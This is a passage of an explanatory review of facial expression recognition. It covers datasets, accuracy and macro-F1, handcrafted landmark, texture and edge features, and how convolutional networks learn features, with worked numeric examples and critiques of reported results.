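# Facial expression recognition from handcrafted and learned features: reported accuracy and how far it carries over to new datasets and people

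## The task, the datasets and the measures of success

Facial expression recognition (FER) is the computer vision task of assigning an expression label, such as "happy" or "angry", to an image or video of a face. The labels come from psychology. Developers have tried FER in driver monitoring, pain assessment, online teaching and advertising research, according to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of 167 studies by Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026). Most systems choose from a fixed list of seven or eight labels, and papers usually lead with accuracy, the share of test faces labelled correctly.

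### What the label describes

The label describes what the face shows. Georgiou and colleagues use "FER" only for recognising the displayed expression, and "facial affect recognition" for inferring a state that nobody can observe directly, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. Whether the displayed expression is good evidence of the felt emotion is a separate dispute.

Michael Lyons and two colleagues planned and assembled JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), one of the oldest datasets in the field, in 1996 for a study of face perception. Each label records "the expression that we asked the subject to pose" (Lyons, 2021, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*), and the study made no claim about what the volunteers felt. The label on a photograph from the web is usually an annotator's judgement of a stranger's face. A classifier with 95% accuracy has therefore matched the requested pose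 or the annotator's judgement 95% of the time.

The usual labels are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed these six in 1971 as expressions that people recognise across cultures. Lyons traces the idea back to Charles Darwin, whose list also included contempt, and says that universality remains controversial. Nearly all datasets add a neutral class, and some add contempt.

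Ekman and Friesen also devised the Facial Action Coding System, which describes a face by its muscle movements, called action units. Action unit 12 pulls the lip corners and action unit 6 raises the cheeks; together they conventionally count as a sign of happiness. Coding action units takes professional training and costs orders of magnitude more than having a crowd worker label the whole face, which costs one or two US cents according to *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). This largely explains why the large datasets have whole-face labels.

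### One photograph, from camera to label

Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, built a system simple enough to follow from end to end. Their input was a video frame of 640 by 480 pixels. A face detector located the face, and they resized that region to 96 by 96 grey pixels. They then subtracted the mean brightness and rescaled the variance, so that a dim photograph and a bright one gave similar inputs. Three layers of small filters (64, 128 and 256 of them, each five pixels square) converted the pixels into numbers that measure local patterns. A layer of 300 units combined those numbers, and the last layer produced one score $z_k$ for each expression $k$. A function called softmax turned the scores into probabilities:

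$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are eight labels, and a face scores 3 for happy, 1 for surprised and 0 for the other six. The probabilities are then about 0.70 for happy, 0.09 for surprised and 0.03 for each of the rest. The system outputs only the most probable label, "happy", so the result omits the second most probable, "surprised".

Many pipelines include an alignment step, which this one skipped for the laboratory images. *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the standard sequence: detect the face, locate its landmarks (points such as the mouth corners), shift and rotate the image until the landmarks sit at reference positions, and correct the illumination. After alignment, each pixel position covers roughly the same part of every face, so a tilted head no longer looks like a change of expression.

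Features are the numbers the classifier uses to make its decision. A handcrafted feature, such as the angle formed by three landmarks, is computed with a formula that a person designed. A learned feature is the output of a neural network, called the backbone, whose weights were fitted to data. A hybrid classifier uses both kinds, and combining them is called fusion. Either a softmax layer, as above, or a separate classifier can make the final decision.

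Errors early in the pipeline carry through to the end. Images in the widely used FER2013 dataset measure only 48 by 48 pixels, and *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) reports that most landmark detectors fail at that resolution and quality. A hybrid classifier that needs landmark angles is therefore at a disadvantage on FER2013 before classification begins.

### The datasets

Most of the results discussed here come from eight datasets. Three are lab datasets of posed expressions: JAFFE, CK+ (the extended Cohn-Kanade dataset) and KDEF (the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces). The other five are in-the-wild datasets, which researchers gathered from the web and then labelled.

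For JAFFE, volunteers at Kyushu University photographed themselves while watching their reflection in a plastic pane. The researchers gave them a Japanese word for each expression but did not coach them. The posers and the raters were all Japanese women. *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)* (2020), the later public release of the original study, explains that this restriction was meant to simplify the experiment.

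CK+ consists of short sequences that start from a neutral face and end at the peak of the expression, so researchers must decide which frames to use. Khorrami and colleagues took the first frame and the last three frames of each of the 327 sequences with an expression label, which gave 1,308 images. *OpenAHBU* (2026), which presents a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, reports 920 images from the same dataset, which matches one neutral frame from all 593 sequences plus one peak frame from each labelled sequence. Many researchers also leave out the neutral and contempt classes. Two accuracies reported on CK+ may therefore be based on different images and different numbers of classes.

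The collectors of the web datasets queried search engines with emotion words, ran a face detector on the results, and had people check or label the faces. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how the collectors of FER2013 combined 184 keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity. They used the keyword as the label, and human labellers rejected images where it was wrong. Many of the keyword labels were probably wrong, judging by AffectNet, whose collectors used similar queries but had annotators label the faces afresh. When Mollahosseini and colleagues searched for disgust, their annotators labelled 2.7% of the results as disgusted and 33% as happy.

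FER+ keeps the FER2013 images but replaces their labels. Ten crowd workers labelled each image, each choosing one of eight expressions. In RAF-DB (the Real-world Affective Faces Database), around 40 annotators labelled each image, according to *Faces or Models?* (2026). AffectNet used 12 trained annotators, but only one of them labelled most images, and where a second did, the two often disagreed. For ExpW (Expression in-the-Wild), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *From Facial Expression Recognition to Interpersonal Relation Prediction*, paired emotion words with occupations such as "lawyer" and annotated the resulting faces by hand. ExpW has no official training and test split. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) kept the 33,374 faces with a detection confidence above 60 and split them four to one.

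| Dataset | Size | People | Setting | Source of the labels | Class balance | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 213 photographs | 10 | Lab, posed | Requested expression; 60 raters also scored the images | Nearly even | Lyons |
| CK+ | 593 sequences, 327 with an expression label | 123 | Lab, posed | One expression per labelled sequence, plus action units | Neutral is 25% of the 1,308-image version | Khorrami and colleagues; *OpenAHBU* |
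| KDEF | 4,900 photographs | 70 | Lab, posed | Requested expression | Even | Commonly quoted figures |
| FER2013 | 35,887 images | Unknown | Web | Search keyword, then a human check | Happy 25%, disgust 1.5% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| FER+ | The FER2013 images | Unknown | Web | Ten crowd workers per image | Very few disgust and contempt | Barsoum and colleagues |
| RAF-DB | About 30,000 images, 15,339 in the seven-class subset | Unknown | Web | About 40 annotators per image | Uneven | *Faces or Models?* |
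| AffectNet | Over 1,000,000 images, about 450,000 labelled by hand | Unknown | Web | One trained annotator for most images | Among eight expressions, happy 46%, contempt 1.6% | Mollahosseini and colleagues |
| ExpW | 91,793 faces | Unknown | Web | Manual annotation | Neutral 31% of the 33,374-face subset | Zhang and colleagues; *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* |

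Later papers sometimes copy these counts incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues give 35,587 images for FER2013, but the seven class counts in the contest paper add up to 35,887. *Learning All-in-One Face Analysis Model from Unlabeled Video* (2026) gives 3,076 test images for RAF-DB. The official figure, also given in *SRE-FER* (2026), is 3,068, which brings the total to 15,339 with the 12,271 training images. *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), a survey, puts the whole RAF-DB collection at 29,672 images, but most experiments use only the seven-class subset, about half of it.

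The size of AffectNet is less clear. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) gives 420,299 labelled images, while *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports more than 290,000. The two figures probably count different things. The class table in the dataset paper sums to 456,349 images, and subtracting the 36,000 images with two annotations, which were reserved as a test set, leaves about 420,000. The table also shows that 137,380 of the hand-labelled images have no usable expression label, because the annotator found no proper face, was uncertain, or saw an expression outside the list. The remaining 318,969 images, including test images, have one of the eight expression labels.

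### Accuracy, recall, precision and macro-F1

Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of test images. It treats every image alike, so common expressions dominate it wherever the classes are uneven. Three other measures look at one expression at a time. Recall for anger is the share of truly angry faces that the classifier labels angry. Precision for anger is the share of faces labelled angry that really are angry. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. With $TP$ for correct detections of an expression, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses:

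$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all expressions, so a class with five images counts as much as a class with five thousand.

Take 100 test faces, 90 of them happy, and a classifier that answers "happy" almost every time:

| True expression | Faces | Labelled happy | Labelled angry | Labelled fearful |
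|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fearful | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Its accuracy is 91%. For happy, recall is 1 and precision is 90/99, so F1 is 0.95. For angry, precision is 1 because the single "angry" label was correct, but recall is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. For fearful, F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of these three F1 scores, which is 0.43.

Real classifiers show a milder version of this. On FER+, the best network from Barsoum and colleagues had a recall of 94% for happiness and 90% for neutral, but 26% for disgust and 4% for contempt. It labelled more than half of the contemptuous faces neutral. Barsoum and colleagues attribute the two low recalls to the small number of training examples for those labels. The test set also seems to have had few contempt images, since the reported percentages fit a total of 24, with one classified correctly. The average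 of the eight recalls is 63%. *SRE-FER* reports macro-F1 alongside accuracy on RAF-DB because that dataset is imbalanced. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five models on photographs of children and found that macro-F1 fell further than accuracy on the harder image sets.

The make-up of the test set matters as much as the choice of measure. If every class has the same number of test images, accuracy equals average recall, and a bias towards "happy" no longer raises the score. The example classifier's accuracy would drop from 91% to 40% on such a set, with no change in its behaviour. AffectNet's validation set, which most papers report results on, is balanced, with 500 images per expression. Someone who labelled every face "happy" would be right on 46% of AffectNet's hand-labelled expressions and on 12.5% of the eight-class validation set.

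### From handcrafted features to vision-language models

Until about 2013, most systems computed handcrafted texture or shape features and passed them to a classifier such as a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin. The FER2013 contest, with 56 teams, publicly tested learned features on new data. The winning convolutional network (a neural network built from layers of small filters) reached 71.2% accuracy, and the best entry without learned features reached 67.5%. Goodfellow and colleagues called the difference "not extreme". The difference was smaller on the posed images of CK+, where Khorrami and colleagues list 95.1% for a support vector machine on texture codes and 95.7% for their own network, both for six expressions. Convolutional networks trained first on large face-recognition collections later became the standard. From about 2020, researchers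 added Transformers, networks that relate distant parts of the face to one another directly. Since 2023, some have turned to vision-language models, which train on images paired with text and can match a face to a written description of an expression. Vision-language models account for 22% of the 2025 and 2026 studies that Georgiou and colleagues analysed.

The same survey reports within-dataset accuracy, which is accuracy on test images from the same dataset as the training images. Its highest figure for RAF-DB is 92.57%, reached by both MHAN, a small convolutional network from 2026, and a Transformer from 2024. For AffectNet with seven classes, the highest is 68.37%, from QWTR, a 2025 model that combines a convolutional network with a Transformer. With eight classes, MHAN has the highest accuracy among the 2025 and 2026 entries at 65.08%, though the table also lists a 2020 network at 68.50%.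 Adding language has not yet clearly improved accuracy on these tests. FER-Former, which adds the text encoder of the vision-language model CLIP, reaches 91.30% on RAF-DB.

Small differences among the highest accuracies mean little. The top five RAF-DB results lie within 0.52 percentage points of each other, or 16 of the 3,068 test images, and the standard error of a single such accuracy, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is about half a point. The accuracies of 92.57% and 68.37% are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a test set with uneven class sizes and the second from a balanced one, where fear and disgust count as much as happiness.

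## Handcrafted features: landmarks, texture and edges

A contracting facial muscle changes how a face looks mainly by moving parts of it, such as the mouth corners, and by altering the surface of the skin, for example by furrowing the brow. Landmark distances and angles measure the movement, while texture and edge features capture the skin surface and some of the face's shape. Texture and edge features usually work on greyscale images, so they miss colour changes such as blushing.

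Georgiou and colleagues write that the handcrafted features in use before 2013 transferred poorly to new people, lighting and head poses. The formulas for these features explain much of this, because each one removes certain differences between photographs exactly and leaves others unchanged.

### Distances and angles between landmarks

A landmark detector takes an image of a face and returns the coordinates of a fixed set of points on it. The detector in Dlib, a free software library, returns 68 points: 17 along the jaw, 10 on the eyebrows, 9 on the nose, 12 around the eyes and 20 around the lips.

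The simplest measurement is the distance between two points. A distance in pixels doubles when the image doubles in size, so researchers divide it by the distance between the eyes or resize every face to a standard scale beforehand. Angles need no such correction. For a landmark $B$ with two other landmarks $A$ and $C$, the angle at $B$ is

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{(A-B)\cdot(C-B)}{\lVert A-B\rVert\,\lVert C-B\rVert}$$

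Cha and Kwon (2026) compute 17 such angles in *Facial Emotion Recognition via Fusion of Deep and Handcrafted Features*: two on the eyebrows, four at the eyes, one on the nose and ten around the mouth. One is the angle at the mouth corner between the lines to the middle of the upper and lower lips. If the corner is at (40, 100), the upper lip at (60, 90) and the lower lip at (60, 110), with the second coordinate counted downwards, the vectors from the corner to the lips are (20, −10) and (20, 10). Their dot product is 400 − 100 = 300, and each has length $\sqrt{500}$, so the angle is arccos(300/500), or 53.1°. If the mouth opens until the lips are at (60, 85) and (60, 115), the angle grows to 73.7°.

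Doubling the photograph's width and height changes the fraction to 1200/2000, which is still 0.6. Rotating the original by a quarter turn changes the lines to (10, 20) and (−10, 20), whose dot product is still 300. The angle is therefore the same in a larger print or when the head tilts towards the shoulder.

Turning the head to the side changes the angle, because it shortens horizontal distances in the image and leaves vertical ones almost unchanged. If the mouth is roughly flat and the camera is far away, a 30° turn multiplies horizontal distances by 0.87. The lines become (17.3, −10) and (17.3, 10), and the angle rises to 60°. A mouth seen from the front would also give 60° if it were open about 15% further, so this angle alone can't distinguish the two cases. Other facial angles change as well, so a classifier could in principle learn to correct for the turn, but only if its training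 images included turned heads.

An error in a landmark has a similar effect. If the mouth is 40 pixels wide and the detector places its corner three pixels too far inwards, the angle becomes 60.9°. On a FER2013 image, where the mouth may span only 16 pixels, a one-pixel error is enough to cause a similar change.

Geometric features also leave out the skin between the landmarks. Two faces with the same landmark positions have the same angles, even if only one has a wrinkled nose.

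### Local binary patterns

A local binary pattern (LBP) is a code for the texture around one pixel. Take a patch of nine brightness values:

$$\begin{matrix}100 & 85 & 95\\ 110 & \mathbf{90} & 120\\ 90 & 60 & 70\end{matrix}$$

Compare each neighbour with the centre, and write 1 if it is at least as bright and 0 if it is darker. Clockwise from the top left, this gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Multiply these digits by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and add up the results:

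$$\text{LBP} = \sum_{p=0}^{7} s(g_p - g_c)\,2^p, \qquad s(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

Here $g_c$ is the centre pixel and $g_p$ are its neighbours. The code is 1 + 4 + 8 + 64 + 128 = 205. Adding 30 to every pixel leaves all eight comparisons unchanged, so the code is still 205. Any other lighting change that keeps the pixels in the same order of brightness also leaves the code unchanged, but a shadow whose edge crosses the patch changes it.

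The comparisons discard the size of each difference, so neighbours of 91 and 120 both produce a 1. They are also sensitive to noise. In the example, the bottom-left neighbour exactly equals the centre, and if camera noise lowers it from 90 to 89, the code drops from 205 to 141. Smooth skin has many such near-ties. *Histogram-based Local Descriptors for Facial Expression Recognition (FER)* (Turan and Lam, 2018), which compares 27 handcrafted features, lists sensitivity to random noise as the main weakness of LBP. One remedy, the local ternary pattern, adds a third value for neighbours that differ little from the centre, but the resulting feature has twice as many numbers.

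The codes are names for patterns, and 205 is not "more" of anything than 141. A classifier therefore receives counts of how often each code occurs. If researchers count over the whole face, they lose the position of every pattern, and a crease beside the mouth adds to the same total as a crease between the eyebrows. In 2004 Ahonen, Hadid and Pietikäinen, in *Face Recognition with Local Binary Patterns*, solved this by dividing the face into a grid and counting separately in each region $R_j$:

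$$H_{i,j} = \#\{(x,y)\in R_j : \text{code at }(x,y) = i\}$$

They then joined the regional histograms end to end. With 256 codes and a 7 by 7 grid, this describes a face with 12,544 numbers. To shorten the description, they kept separate counts only for the 58 "uniform" patterns, whose digits change between 0 and 1 at most twice around the circle. These patterns correspond to simple structures such as edges, spots and flat areas. All other codes share one more bin, which reduces the total to 49 × 59 = 2,891. Code 205 goes into the shared bin because its digits change four times.

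Ahonen and his co-authors used the method to recognise people. With extra weight on the most informative regions, it identified the right person in 97% of 1,195 photographs in which the expression differed from the stored picture. The histograms hold a great deal of information about identity, much of which survives a change of expression. This is a problem for FER because an expression classifier has to learn to ignore that information.

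Whether LBP works at all depends largely on dividing the face into regions. Galkaduwa (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Handcrafted Feature Learning and Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on LBP histograms. It reached 25.0% accuracy on CK+, 25.0% on FER2013 and 14.7% on KDEF, where guessing among seven equally common expressions gives 14.3%. On CK+ and FER2013, the classifier gave a large share of the faces the same label, and always choosing the most common expression would give about 25% on either dataset. Galkaduwa concludes that local texture is insufficient for the task. A more likely explanation is that the histograms were counted over the whole face, since the description of the method mentions no division into regions.

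Turan and Lam divided 150-by-150-pixel faces from CK+ into regions and tested LBP on six expressions, keeping each person in turn out of the training images. Accuracy was 91.8% with 25 regions and 95.3% with 121. On stills from films, the same increase in regions raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.5%. Smaller regions record position more precisely, but they also make the feature longer (7,139 numbers for 121 regions) and less tolerant of poor alignment. With 121 regions, each is about 14 pixels wide, so a modest shift of the face moves a mouth corner into the next region.

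Low resolution hurts some texture features less than others. Local phase quantisation codes the phase of the brightness waves around each pixel and is designed to withstand blur. It reached 56.4% accuracy on the film stills at 50 by 50 pixels, compared with 48.4% for LBP.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the direction and strength of the edges in each part of an image. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 to detect pedestrians.

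The calculation starts with the change of brightness at each pixel. Subtract the left neighbour from the right one to get $g_x$, and the upper neighbour from the lower one to get $g_y$. The strength and direction of the gradient are

$$m=\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}, \qquad \varphi=\arctan\frac{g_y}{g_x}$$

with directions running from 0° to 180°, so that a dark-to-light edge counts the same as a light-to-dark one. If the left and right neighbours are 60 and 100 and the upper and lower ones 70 and 110, both differences are 40. The strength is 56.6 and the direction 45°.

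The next step sums these strengths over small squares called cells. Cha and Kwon use cells of 5 by 5 pixels and six ranges of direction, each 30° wide. The example pixel adds 56.6 to the range from 30° to 60°. Once all 25 pixels are added, the cell is described by six totals. These totals change little if an edge moves by a pixel or two inside the cell, so HOG tolerates some misalignment.

Cells are then grouped into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2. The 24 totals in a block form a vector $v$, and normalisation divides them by their overall size, commonly with the formula

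$$v' = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adding 30 to every pixel has no effect on the result, because the subtraction in the first step removes it. Doubling every brightness value doubles both $v$ and its length, and the division cancels that almost exactly.

Cha and Kwon apply HOG to a crop of 25 by 30 pixels, divided into 5 × 6 = 30 cells. Blocks advance one cell at a time, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 blocks of 24 numbers each, or 480 numbers in all. Other settings produce much longer features. *An Improved Facial Expression Recognition Method Using Combined HOG and Gabor Features* (Hasan, 2022) describes a layout with 105 blocks and nine directions, which produces 3,780 numbers.

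The choice of crop matters as much as the formula. Cha and Kwon's crop covers only the nose and mouth, because a neural network they examined concentrated on that area. None of the 480 numbers describes the eyes or eyebrows, so the handcrafted part of their system represents them with only six angles. The mouth corners set the left and right sides of the crop, so when a smile widens the mouth, the crop widens too, and resizing it to the standard size removes most of the difference. HOG still captures the curve of the lips, but their width has to come from the angles or the neural network.

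HOG is more sensitive to head tilt than landmark angles are. When HOG groups edges into six ranges of direction, tilting the head by 30° moves every edge into the neighbouring range and shifts it to other cells. A HOG system therefore needs an alignment step that levels the eyes.

### Gabor filters and SIFT

A Gabor filter measures how strongly stripes of one width and one direction are present at one place in the image. It multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped weight that fades with distance from the centre. Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, who collected JAFFE, were the first to apply such filters to facial expressions. In *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)* they give the filter as

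$$G_{+}(\vec r)=\frac{k^2}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-k^2\lVert \vec r\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\left[\cos(\vec k\cdot\vec r)-e^{-\sigma^2/2}\right]$$

Here $\vec r$ is the offset from the centre, $\vec k$ (of length $k$) sets the spacing and direction of the stripes, and $\sigma$ sets how many stripes fit under the bell. Subtracting the constant from the cosine makes the response to uniform brightness zero. A partner filter $G_-$ replaces the bracketed term with a sine. If a wrinkle shifts by a few pixels, the responses $R_+$ and $R_-$ can change sign, but their combined amplitude $\sqrt{R_+^2+R_-^2}$ changes slowly. Landmarks therefore don't have to be located as precisely for these filters as for angles.

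The researchers used Gabor filters with stripes 4, 8 and 16 pixels apart in six directions, which gives 18 amplitudes at each of 34 points on the face. They compared these with a purely geometric description, the distances from the tip of the nose to the other 33 points. For each woman photographed, they calculated how similar her pictures were to one another according to each description and according to human ratings of the expressions. The average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.57 for the Gabor filters and 0.37 for geometry. The filters did better for eight of the nine women included in the average. Detector errors cannot explain the weak result for geometry, since the researchers placed the points by hand. The researchers attribute it to changes in skin texture, which distances do not capture. However, the comparison used plain distances with no training, and a trained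 classifier could make better use of the same points.

Gabor features take much more computation and storage when researchers apply the filters at every pixel instead of at chosen points. Hasan reports 663,552 numbers per face, which matches 72 filters at every pixel of a 96 by 96 image. A FER2013 photograph has only 2,304 pixels. Most of the 663,552 numbers are redundant, and Hasan compressed them with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a smaller set of combinations.

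SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, is closely related to HOG. It describes the area around a point with 16 small histograms of eight edge directions each, or 128 numbers. Standard SIFT measures these directions relative to the size and main direction of the local pattern, so the numbers change little when the image is zoomed or rotated. The number of points can differ from face to face, but most classifiers need an input of fixed length. A bag of visual words provides one. Researchers group the SIFT descriptors from all training images into, say, 1,000 clusters, called "words". For a new face, they assign each descriptor to the nearest cluster and count how often each word occurs. This gives 1,000 counts for every face, regardless of its number of points. As with LBP, the counts contain no information about position unless researchers compute them separately for each region.

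Radu Ionescu, Marius Popescu and Cristian Grozea used this approach in the FER2013 contest. Theirs was the entry that reached 67.5% without learned features.

### Turned, covered and badly located faces

Regional histograms and landmark angles both depend on locating the face correctly. A turned head makes this harder and also distorts the measurements. Cha and Kwon used only the frontal photographs in KDEF because finding the landmarks and cropping the nose and mouth require a nearly frontal view. Galkaduwa also used only the frontal photographs. These make up a fifth of the dataset, so the experiments did not measure accuracy on the other four fifths.

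Covering part of the face affects landmark features differently from texture and edge features. If a hand hides the mouth, Dlib's detector still returns all 20 lip points, at positions it estimates from the rest of the face. The angles calculated from these points look normal even though the mouth is hidden. LBP and HOG record the hand's texture and edges in the mouth region. The values around the eyes stay correct, so a regional histogram loses only part of its information, but a classifier trained on uncovered faces may still give the hand a lot of weight.

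A single misplaced landmark can distort several features. In Cha and Kwon's system, each mouth corner is used to compute four of the 17 angles. It also sets one side of the HOG crop, so misplacing it stretches or shifts the contents of all 30 cells. Combining handcrafted features does not protect against these errors when the features share the same landmarks. Detectors also make larger landmark errors on some groups of people than on others.

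### Classifiers built only from handcrafted features

Each family of features leaves out something that another measures, which is a good reason to combine them. Hasan trained a support vector machine on FER2013 and obtained 57.17% accuracy with HOG, 60.02% with Gabor filters and 63.82% with both. But the test set also contained images from the training set, so all three figures are probably too high. The overlap may also exaggerate the benefit of combining, since a longer feature vector makes it easier to fit the training images closely. Even with this overlap, the combined classifier scored below the 2013 SIFT entry.

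Premananda, Harakannanavar and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Fusion-Based Facial Expression Dataset and a Machine Learning Approach*, combined HOG and LBP with a keypoint feature. The keypoint method finds corners with strong contrast and then compares the brightness of pairs of pixels around each one, much as LBP does. Instead of joining the three features end to end, Premananda and colleagues add them with weights $w_i$ that maximise the Fisher ratio:

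$$\frac{\sum_c \lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_c\sum_{x\in c}\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the average for each expression, $\mu_c$, lies from the overall average $\mu$. The denominator measures how much faces $x$ with the same expression differ from one another, so a feature that separates the expressions better gets more weight. Features can be added this way only if they have equal length, and the paper does not explain how its three very different features meet that condition.

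With a support vector machine, the method reached 98.74% accuracy on CK+. On FERG-DB, a set of cartoon faces, accuracy is 94% in the results table and about 96% in the text. The CK+ result is hard to interpret because Premananda and colleagues do not describe the split or say whether the same person could appear in both training and test images. They also describe CK+ as having seven expressions, including contempt but not neutral, while their results include neutral but not contempt. They give no results for HOG, LBP or keypoints alone in the same set-up, so the contribution of the weighting is unknown. They acknowledge that both datasets are controlled and do not reflect real-world conditions.

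Other handcrafted classifiers have scored far lower on CK+. Two earlier methods that Cha and Kwon ran as baselines for their hybrid classifier reached 60% and 63%.

| Features and classifier | Dataset | Expressions | Test images | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, SVM | CK+ | 7 | 20% of images, separation of people not stated | 98.4% | Galkaduwa |
| HOG, SVM | KDEF, frontal | 7 | 20% of images, new people | 58.2% | Galkaduwa |
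| HOG, SVM | FER2013 | 7 | Official test set | 44.0% | Galkaduwa |
| HOG, LBP and keypoints, SVM | CK+ | 7 | Split not described | 98.7% | Premananda and colleagues |
| HOG and Gabor, SVM | FER2013 | 7 | Includes training images | 63.8% | Hasan |
| LBP in 121 regions, nearest neighbour | CK+ | 6 | Each person in turn | 95.3% | Turan and Lam |
| LBP in 121 regions, nearest neighbour | BAUM-2i, film stills | 6 | Each tenth of the images in turn | 59.5% | Turan and Lam |
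| Two earlier handcrafted methods | CK+ | 7 | Each fifth of the images in turn | 60–63% | Cha and Kwon |
| Two earlier handcrafted methods | RAF-DB | 6 | Official test set | 61–63% | Cha and Kwon |
| Two earlier handcrafted methods | AffectNet | 7 | Official test set | 31–36% | Cha and Kwon |

Part of the spread in accuracy on CK+ may come from the choice of images. Cha and Kwon used one peak image from each of the 327 labelled sequences. Galkaduwa used roughly 980 images, which is consistent with three frames per sequence. Neighbouring frames in a sequence are nearly identical, so the test becomes much easier if they appear in both the training and test sets.

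That explanation does not account for Turan and Lam's results, because they kept each person's images together on CK+ and still obtained high accuracy. Their results are the best guide to how much the choice of handcrafted feature matters, because they put all 27 features through the same procedure. On CK+, the strongest feature reached 95.9% at its best setting, and LBP was within a point of it. On the film stills, which vary in pose, age and lighting, the highest accuracy was 62.4%, from a method that applies LBP to the output of Gabor filters. Plain LBP was three points lower. Accuracy fell by more than 30 points between the posed laboratory faces and the film stills, about ten times the gap between plain LBP and the best feature on the stills.

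## Learned features and how they are combined with handcrafted ones

HOG and LBP apply the same formula to every dataset. A convolutional network does similar arithmetic on small patches of pixels, but training on labelled images sets its weights.

### From pixels to a feature vector

A convolutional filter multiplies each pixel in a patch by a weight, adds up the results and moves on to the next patch. With weights $w$, an offset $b$ and brightness values $g$, its output at one position is

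$$a(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{i,j}w_{i,j}\,g(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

The maximum turns negative results into 0. Without some such bend, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

A filter with weights of +1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 at the bottom, and with $b = 0$, outputs 280 − 220 = 60 on the nine-pixel patch from the LBP example. It responds to a bright strip above a dark one, which is much the same thing HOG measures with its vertical difference $g_y$. A network instead learns its weights during training, and the resulting filters may or may not look like edge detectors.

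Running one filter over the whole image produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 square. This halves the width and height of the map and, like the cells in HOG, makes small shifts matter less. Filters in the next layer take all the maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as the corner of a mouth.

*Facial expression recognition using HOG and LBP features with convolutional neural network* (Abdulsattar and Hussain, 2022) uses three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. If pooling follows each layer, the maps shrink to 112, 56 and then 28 pixels across, and each number in the last maps depends on a region of the image 22 pixels square. The next layer takes those maps as a single vector of 28 × 28 × 128 = 100,352 numbers and reduces it to 128 numbers,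 which requires 12.8 million weights. Abdulsattar and Hussain trained this network on CK+, which has 327 labelled sequences.

Deeper networks produce shorter feature vectors. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, then averages over the grid to get 512 numbers for the whole face. None of these numbers has an agreed meaning, unlike a handcrafted feature such as the angle at a mouth corner.

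### From the vector to probabilities

The last layer gives each expression $k$ its own weights $w_k$ and computes a score from the feature vector $v$. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$, as in the earlier example, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$z_k=w_k\cdot v+b_k,\qquad \frac{p_j}{p_k}=e^{\,z_j-z_k}$$

Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a lead of 2 makes one label $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as another.

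Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct label $y$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score for label $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct label and $p_k$ otherwise. If a happy face gets probabilities of 0.70 for happy and 0.09 for surprised, the loss is 0.36, and training pushes the happy score up in proportion to 0.30 and the surprised score down in proportion to 0.09. Training also passes these errors back through the layers to adjust the filters. Handcrafted features have no weights to adjust, so in a hybrid classifier training can change only how the network uses them.

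### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A few hundred faces are too few to determine millions of weights, so researchers often start with a network already trained, or pretrained, on a larger collection of images for another task. They replace its last layer with one that has an output for each expression, then fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on faces with expression labels.

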